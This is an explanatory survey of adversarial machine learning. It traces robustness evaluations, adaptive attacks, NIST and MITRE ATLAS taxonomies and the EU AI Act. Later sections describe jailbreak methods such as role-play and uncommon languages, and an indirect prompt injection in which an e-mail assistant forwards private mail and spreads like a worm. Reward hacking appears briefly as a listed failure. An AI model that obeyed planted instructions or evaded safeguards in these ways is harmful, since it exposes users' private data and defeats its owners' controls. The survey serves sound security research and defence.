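Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on the size of a change describe real threats poorly. They defend using them because they make the problem well defined and test a necessary condition for robustness. An attacker who can make any change that preserves an image's content can also make a tiny one, so a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against that attacker too. But a model that withstands tiny changes can still fail against other changes that preserve the content, as the lines across the MNIST digits showed.

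They also give a reason to do the research even if there is no attacker. Programs that match people's accuracy on ordinary images can do no better than guess on slightly altered ones, which suggests that the programs reach their decisions differently from people. Anyone who wants to measure that difference can use an unrealistic attacker. Gilmer and colleagues direct their criticism at papers that claim to improve security.

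For security, the two sides disagree about how far a defender should rely on predictions about attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. Carlini and colleagues want a defence to succeed even against an attacker who knows how it works. The first approach suits a spam filter whose operators see new attacks quickly and can retrain it. It is riskier if a system is hard to change or a single failure does great harm. A security evaluation curve can be useful to both sides because it shows performance against both weak and strong attackers.

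### Defences that failed a second test

Researchers need to test a defence against a competent version of whichever attacker they choose, but they often failed to do this. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge, but none proved it mathematically.

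Seven of the nine defences relied on "obfuscated gradients", meaning that they made the gradient missing, random or useless to a standard attack without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, while keeping to each paper's own threat model. Four of the seven, when used on their own, had zero accuracy under attack. The other two defences used adversarial training. The stronger of these still classified 47% of attacked images correctly, and its designers' claims stood.

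Some of the warning signs are easy to check. An attack that uses the gradient should do at least as well as one without access to it, and an attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed. If either expectation fails in a test, the attack is probably faulty.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues turned such lessons into advice. They recommended that a paper state a threat model and test its defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed for that particular defence. Running existing attacks with their usual settings is not enough, because their designers tuned them against older defences. Researchers should also try as hard as they can to break their own defences.

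Carlini and colleagues also reject tests against an attacker who does not know the defence exists. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had used this attacker, which they called "zero-knowledge", only to show that some defences failed even against so weak an attacker. They later regretted not saying so clearly, and asked others not to cite their paper as support for weak tests. Biggio and Roli use "zero knowledge" differently, for an attacker who has only approximations of the model and its data.

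Researchers increasingly followed the advice, but many new defences still failed. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They got past all 13 of the recent defences they chose from three leading conferences, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended model. Almost all of these defences had already been tested with adaptive attacks, but researchers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without working out how to change it for the new one.

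Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so they are not a random sample, but the team reported every defence it had picked. Their attacks required no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. They concluded that the problem was how researchers tested their defences.

The same problem has returned with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks using other software. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) reports that most tests of defences for agents still use fixed attacks.

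### What exactly the attacker knows

An adaptive attacker knows about the defence, but terms such as "black-box" don't specify what else the attacker knows. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) replace these terms with a list of what the attacker knows about the model, the data, the training process and the defence. Biggio and Roli's earlier list had no separate entry for the defence.

Within each category, one item ranks above another if the attacker can work out the second from the first. Scores rank above labels, for example, because the label is the class with the highest score. If the attacker cannot work out either item from the other, the framework does not rank them. Two threat models are therefore comparable only when one attacker knows at least as much as the other in every category.

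Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 papers on attacks against image classifiers, mostly from 2022 or later. None of the attacks used any information about a defence. They then compared published results from 20 of the papers. To avoid crediting an attack with mistakes that the model makes anyway, they use the score

(error rate under attack)² − (ordinary error rate)²

One attack used the target model's training data and training method to build surrogate models, and it caused errors on 93.5% of images without any access to the target. The ordinary error rate was about 25%, so the score is 0.935² − 0.25², or about 0.81. With access to the target's parameters, the same method caused errors on 97.8% of images. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that attacks through surrogates may be easier than researchers had thought.

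Their evidence for this is mixed. Three other attacks without access to the model had success rates of 19%, 72% and 80%. The papers used different networks and allowed different amounts of change. None of these four attacks was tested against a defended model.

### Who counts as an adversary

Describing attackers by their goals and knowledge leaves open whether they are in the wrong. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kendra Albert and three colleagues, including Kumar, argued that calling someone an adversary is a political choice, since the person evading a system may be a dissident hiding from surveillance. In that case, a defence that makes face recognition harder to fool helps the government looking for the dissident.

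Threat models are written from the point of view of whoever runs the system. In one scenario from Gilmer and colleagues, people on a banned list disguise their faces to enter a guarded area. The analysis is the same whether they are thieves or protesters, so it is not enough to decide whether anyone should build the defence. Böhme and Kirchner's account of counter-forensics includes a similar case, that of a whistle-blower.

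### Harder problems with language models

Research on large language models dropped many of the artificial limits that Gilmer and colleagues had criticised. Attackers can type anything they like into a chatbot, and real users do attack chatbots. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that this realism has made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong and the change to the image is within a set limit. A jailbreak, an input that gets a chatbot past its safeguards, succeeds if the answer is harmful, but harm has no formal definition, so researchers often use a second language model to judge the answers. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is useless. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge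 can also score almost perfectly while missing the harmful answers that the judge misses.

There is also no obvious limit on the attacker. Any input might draw out a harmful answer, but asking a chatbot to repeat a harmful sentence reveals nothing new about the chatbot. In some threat models, the attacker can even retrain the model. This would make no sense for an image classifier, because the attacker could simply train it to be wrong.

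Prompt injection is somewhat better defined. The attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page, and testers can check whether the system carried out the forbidden action. But companies update their models without announcing it, so other researchers often cannot repeat a test on the same system.

Rando and colleagues consider the reply that the field has at last taken on real security problems, which were always going to be messier. They also accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but answer that this is progress against the average attack, while the worst case has hardly improved and most models still produce harmful answers under attack. They recommend that each paper state whether it demonstrates a real danger or studies a well-defined problem to improve understanding, and that readers judge it accordingly. Following this recommendation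 would have answered much of the 2018 criticism, which targeted papers that studied an artificial problem and presented it as security.

### AI systems as researchers

Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. Rando and colleagues reported that people find stronger attacks on language models than algorithms do. Both claims assume that a person does the reasoning an attack requires.

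*AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can break published image defences without help. Doing so reliably would produce research-quality results, which the paper described as hard but not out of reach for the models of early 2025. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents discovered attack algorithms that outperformed all 30-plus existing methods in tests on language models.

That result undermines the claim that people must design the attacks, although the agents were improving a score on a set task, which is easier than finding the flaw in an unfamiliar defence. *Claudini* acknowledges that the agents produced no fundamentally new kind of method. It suggests that the experimental setup may be the reason, and treats the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

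Apruzzese and colleagues expect an attacker to choose the easiest method that works, and guessing is easier than computing an attack partly because computing one takes skill. If an agent supplies that skill, the comparison may change, which would weaken part of the case that sophisticated attackers are unrealistic. The agent would not, however, give the attacker the full access to a model that the new algorithms need. Few practitioners in the 2023 survey gave outsiders that access, but 48.1% of those surveyed built on models that came from someone else, and an attacker may be able to get the same model from the same source.

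## Official terminology and generative AI, 2019 to 2026

In October 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops technical standards, published a draft glossary of the field, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019). The glossary has 104 entries and draws on more than a dozen earlier papers, including those of the Berkeley group, Biggio and Roli, and Papernot and colleagues.

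Many of the glossary's entries treat rival terms as synonyms. "Causative attack" becomes another name for poisoning, "perfect knowledge" for white-box, "limited knowledge" for gray-box and "zero knowledge" for black-box. This helps readers move between papers but hides some differences. Biggio and Roli's zero-knowledge attacker starts with some knowledge of the model, while the glossary's starts with none but may use context and probe the system. The Berkeley terms "indiscriminate" and "targeted" are also no longer opposites, because the glossary keeps the Berkeley meaning of "indiscriminate" but uses "targeted" for attacks that aim for a chosen wrong label.

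Tabassi and colleagues' draft for NIST divides the field into attacks, defences and consequences. Earlier taxonomies had treated consequences as part of the attacker's goal. The draft separates them because the outcome also depends on the defence and may not be what the attacker intended. For example, a spammer who only wants to get one advertisement through might corrupt a filter so badly that its owner switches it off. NIST never finalised the draft, and withdrew it in March 2023 when a replacement was ready.

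### Microsoft's list of failures

A month after NIST's draft, a group from Microsoft and Harvard University published *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a list for software developers, lawyers and policymakers. It describes 11 intentional failures, which an attacker causes, and six unintentional ones, such as reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. NIST and the Berkeley group left out unintentional failures because they involve no attacker.

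Siva Kumar and colleagues also ask whether each attack violates the traditional notion of authorised access, and they answer no for seven of the 11, including poisoning and model stealing. Someone who reconstructs a model from its outputs, for instance, may use only the access every customer has. The question matters to lawyers because many computer crime laws depend on unauthorised access.

Traditional security terms do not always suit these attacks. The list defines integrity as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system. It classes altered inputs as a breach of integrity, even though an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image modifies only the image, not the system. Microsoft still used the list to add these attacks to its company-wide process for developing secure software.

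### From the Threat Matrix to ATLAS

In October 2020, Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* announced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which the company had produced with MITRE and 11 other organisations. The matrix was meant for security analysts, who detect and respond to attacks. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reported that it was modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of intruders' methods, which more than 80% of companies in one survey already used.

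The matrix grew into ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems (MITRE, *ATLAS*, 2026). ATLAS divides an attack into tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, the ways to achieve them. One tactic is gaining access to an AI model. In the Cagliari model, the designer assumes this access by stating at the start what the attacker knows and can do. An analyst using ATLAS would split Šrndić and Laskov's attack on PDFrate into steps such as reading the documentation, training a surrogate and submitting the altered file.

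By September 2025, ATLAS contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). In that version, MITRE also began recording how much evidence supports each technique. The label "feasible", for example, means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Defenders can now see which techniques rest on laboratory work, which partly answers the complaint that researchers study attacks nobody uses.

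### The two editions of NIST AI 100-2

NIST replaced its 2019 draft with *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (NIST AI 100-2). Alina Oprea of Northeastern University and Apostol Vassilev of NIST wrote the public draft of March 2023. The first final edition appeared in January 2024, although its report number includes "2023". The second edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) also has co-authors from two government bodies, the British AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute.

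Both editions classify attacks by the kind of learning system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The main change in wording concerns a goal specific to generative AI. The 2024 edition called it "abuse", meaning that an attacker turns a system to a new purpose by planting instructions in material it reads. The 2025 edition replaced this with "misuse enablement", meaning that someone gets around restrictions imposed by the system's owner. It now classifies planting instructions to spread false information or promote a fraud as an integrity violation, but still lists "abuse" as a keyword.

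According to its web page for the 2025 edition, NIST replaced the file in April 2025 to update the authors' affiliations and improve the figure descriptions for blind readers. In June it reported an error on page x, which contains most of the index of attacks, and left the correction for a future revision. As of mid-November 2026, the page listed no successor.

The definition of the field also changed. The 2019 draft, following Huang and colleagues, included the design of learning algorithms that resist attack. The 2025 edition keeps this but limits the attacks to those that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leaves ordinary break-ins to other taxonomies. Another NIST web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, defines adversarial machine learning as the process of extracting information from a learning system or manipulating its inputs. That covers only the attacker's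 work, so NIST has used the name in two senses.

### Goals in the 2025 taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive AI from generative AI. Predictive systems, such as spam filters and forensic detectors, assign labels or estimate numbers. Generative systems produce text, images or other content.

For predictive AI, the attacker has one of three goals. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. An integrity violation makes the system produce predictions that serve the attacker. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the training data or the model. For generative AI, the attacker may have a fourth goal, misuse.

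The first two names come from the Berkeley taxonomy, but NIST distinguishes them much as Papernot and colleagues did in 2016. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes still counts as an availability breakdown, but the focused attack, which blocks one chosen message, now fits "targeted poisoning", which is an integrity violation.

In 2019, Tabassi and colleagues treated a privacy violation, the exposure of personal information, as one kind of confidentiality violation. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues made "privacy" the general term, covering both theft of the model and exposure of the training data. They acknowledge that security specialists more often use "confidentiality", but follow the usage of machine learning researchers.

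The 2025 taxonomy also includes attacks on availability that do not tamper with training, a class the Berkeley group had found almost empty. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker needs only the ability to send queries, and sends ones that make the model use unusual amounts of energy or time.

### Capabilities and knowledge

NIST describes capability as control over particular parts of the system. The table shows which capabilities the 2025 edition lists for each kind of AI.

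| Capability | Predictive AI | Generative AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Yes | Yes | Send messages that a spam filter will learn from |
| Model control | Yes | Yes | Retrain a downloaded chatbot so that it no longer refuses requests |
| Query access | Yes | Yes | Send test inputs and observe the answers |
| Testing data control | Yes | No | Alter a picture before a detector examines it |
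| Source code control | Yes | No | Change a software library that the learning algorithm uses |
| Label limit | Yes | No | Poison the training data without choosing the labels |
| Resource control | No | Yes | Edit a web page that a chatbot will read |

A label limit restricts the attacker. The Berkeley group had imposed one in 2008 by assuming that attack messages would always be labeled as spam when SpamBayes trained on them.

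Some attacks need more than one capability. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training examples containing a certain pattern, such as a small sticker on a road sign. The trained model behaves normally until someone shows it a sign with that sticker. The attacker therefore usually needs to control both training data and later inputs. The Berkeley game allows for both kinds of control, but the taxonomy built on it has no separate class for such attacks.

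NIST classifies attackers' knowledge as white-box, gray-box or black-box much as Biggio and Roli do, except that its white-box attacker also knows about any defences and its black-box attacker may know nothing about the system.

Vassilev and colleagues do not apply these definitions consistently. Their example of a gray-box attacker knows a model and its parameters but not its training data. Later, they say that models whose parameters anyone can download offer "ready white-box access", although developers often publish such models without the training data. Biggio and Roli's list, (D, X, f, w), avoids the problem because it separates the training data, D, from the parameters, w.

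### What NIST kept and dropped

Vassilev and colleagues say they want a standard terminology that unifies earlier work. The table compares their scheme with the Berkeley axes and the Cagliari model.

| Earlier element | NIST, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Influence: causative or exploratory (Berkeley) | Stage: training or deployment | Renamed |
| Integrity violation (Berkeley) | Integrity violation | Same name, but now any output that serves the attacker |
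| Availability violation (Berkeley) | Availability breakdown | Now about access to the service, not mainly false positives |
| Privacy violation (Berkeley, by 2011) | Privacy compromise | Extended to the secrets of the model itself |
| Attack specificity: targeted or indiscriminate (Berkeley) | Not a dimension | Dropped, except in names such as "targeted poisoning" |
| Error specificity (Cagliari) | Not a dimension | Dropped |
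| Knowledge as a list of four components (Cagliari) | White-box, gray-box or black-box | Simplified |
| Limits on what the attacker can change (Cagliari) | List of capabilities | Replaced by kinds of access |
| Best attack as an optimisation problem (Cagliari) | Not a dimension | Dropped |
| None | Type of AI system | Added |
| None | Misuse | Added for generative AI |

The missing limits matter most to testers. "Testing data control" means that the attacker can alter inputs, but it doesn't specify by how much, so a tester cannot draw a security evaluation curve from NIST's categories alone. The scheme works better as an index of attacks and defences, and NIST gives each type of attack a code for this purpose.

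### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and red teaming

A large language model's input, called a prompt, usually combines text from several sources. A company that builds a chatbot writes a system prompt describing the chatbot's job and limits. The user's message follows, sometimes with documents or web pages that the software has fetched. The model receives all of this as one sequence of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions to follow and data to process.

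The programmer Simon Willison named the resulting attack "prompt injection" in September 2022. The name refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues used the term "indirect prompt injection" for the version that relies on planted material.

Vassilev and colleagues classify these attacks by who carries them out. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's main user. They call the attack direct prompt injection if the user's text overrides instructions from a more trusted source, such as the system prompt. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, such as a web page's author, and the main user is often the victim.

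The term "jailbreak" came from phone owners who removed manufacturers' restrictions from their devices. NIST defines it as a direct prompting attack that gets around restrictions on a model's output. Some jailbreaks exploit a conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse harmful requests, for example by asking it to play a character. Others phrase a request in a form the safety training did not cover, such as an uncommon language. Still others come from automated searches like those used against image classifiers. NIST also lists jailbreaking as a technique for indirect prompt injection, although its own definition covers only direct attacks.

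Red teaming comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. In AI it usually means attacking a system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The term describes the purpose of the work rather than the technique, since a red team and a criminal may send the same prompt. The 2025 taxonomy blurs this distinction by listing "automated model-based red teaming" among attack techniques. In this method, one model writes jailbreaks, a second receives them and a third judges the answers.

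### Where the older scheme fits badly

The Berkeley scheme can be stretched to cover a jailbreak as an exploratory integrity attack, because a harmful request passes as harmless. But a chatbot's restrictions protect other people from its user, whereas a spam filter protects its user from the attacker. A jailbroken chatbot does what its user asked, and may harm someone who has never used it. NIST's separate category for misuse reflects this difference.

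The Berkeley group's formula for the defender's cost also requires a correct label y for every input. But a request to summarise a report has many acceptable answers, so a tester has to decide what counts as a failure before measuring anything. Rando and colleagues made a similar point about harmful answers.

"Poisoning" has also become less precise. Some chatbots look up documents in a database before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. NIST calls planting a malicious document in that database "knowledge base poisoning" and lists it as a form of indirect prompt injection. The 2019 glossary had made "poisoning" a synonym for "causative", but this attack does not involve retraining the model, so the Berkeley group would call it exploratory.

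### One attack under two schemes

In one of NIST's examples, an attacker sends a user a message containing instructions for the assistant built into the user's e-mail program. When the assistant reads the message, it forwards some of the user's private mail to the attacker. In the table, the attacker wants one particular person's mail and knows only that the assistant can read and send messages.

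| Property | Berkeley, 2006 | NIST, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Not classified | Generative AI |
| Timing | Exploratory, because training is unaffected | Deployment stage |
| Violation or goal | Integrity, because a harmful input passes as harmless | Privacy compromise, through the assistant's access to the mailbox |
| Specificity | Targeted at one person | Not classified |
| Capability | Not classified | Resource control |
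| Knowledge | Not classified | Black-box |

The 2006 scheme covers how the message got past the assistant but not the theft of the mail. Adding the privacy category from 2011 helps, although Huang and colleagues focused mainly on what a classifier reveals about its training data. The 2025 scheme covers both the theft and the access that made it possible. But it would classify the attack the same way if it were aimed at anyone who happened to use the assistant, whereas the Berkeley scheme distinguishes the two cases.

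The attack resembles spam, the oldest case in the field, in that the attacker sends text to a program that reads it on someone else's behalf. But the assistant may act on the text, while a spam filter can only misclassify it. NIST describes an injected message that instructs the assistant to send similar messages to everyone in the user's address book, so that the attack spreads like a computer worm.

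### The wording of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, brought some of this vocabulary into law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against several kinds of attack, listed in the table as worded in the European Commission's *Article 15*.

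| The Act's term | The Act's description | Closest NIST term |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set" | Data poisoning |
| Model poisoning | Manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training" | Model poisoning, which NIST defines more broadly |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" | Evasion |
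| Confidentiality attacks | No description | Privacy compromise |
| Model flaws | No description | None, since a flaw is not an attack |

The Act uses "robustness" much as multimedia forensics does. Article 15 links it to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and covers deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine learning researchers use the word for both, and distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial robustness. A developer who reports a model's "robustness" to adversarial examples may therefore be providing evidence for the Act's cybersecurity requirement.

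Article 15 does not mention prompt injection or jailbreaks. An indirect prompt injection probably falls under its description of adversarial examples, if obeying a planted instruction counts as a mistake. Jailbreaks are harder to classify because the article requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", and a customer who jailbreaks a chatbot is neither clearly unauthorised nor clearly a third party.

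Article 15 does not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety laws. Most systems on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their designs change significantly. The regulation did not change the list of attacks in Article 15.

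The 2026 regulation does address misuse elsewhere in the Act. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned certain AI systems that can generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban can cover a system built for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. Under the regulation's explanatory notes, adequate safeguards must take account of reasonably foreseeable circumvention, which would include many jailbreaks. The notes also permit red teaming to check whether a system complies with the ban on child sexual abuse material.

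### Terms for attacks on agents

In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues included a short section on AI agents, noting that research on agent security was at an early stage. They expected agents to be vulnerable to the same attacks as other generative systems, but with worse consequences, since a hijacked agent can run an attacker's code or send out private data.

MITRE has since added detail to ATLAS without replacing the existing terms. In autumn 2025, it added techniques specific to agents, some of them adapted from a catalogue by the security company Zenity. In February 2026, it used ATLAS to analyse threats to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight (MITRE, 2026). The investigators mapped each attack as a sequence of techniques and looked for "chokepoints", techniques that attackers rely on and that defenders might therefore block first.

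Official bodies classify AI agents differently. NIST treats them as a form of generative AI. The EU's 2026 regulation lists technologies for the organisations that will check high-risk systems, and it puts "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies, separately from generative AI.

Agents also make it harder to separate an attack on the learner from an intrusion into the computers it protects, a distinction the Berkeley group made in 2006. If a planted instruction makes an agent run an attacker's program on its owner's computer, the attacker has both attacked the learner and broken into the computer.
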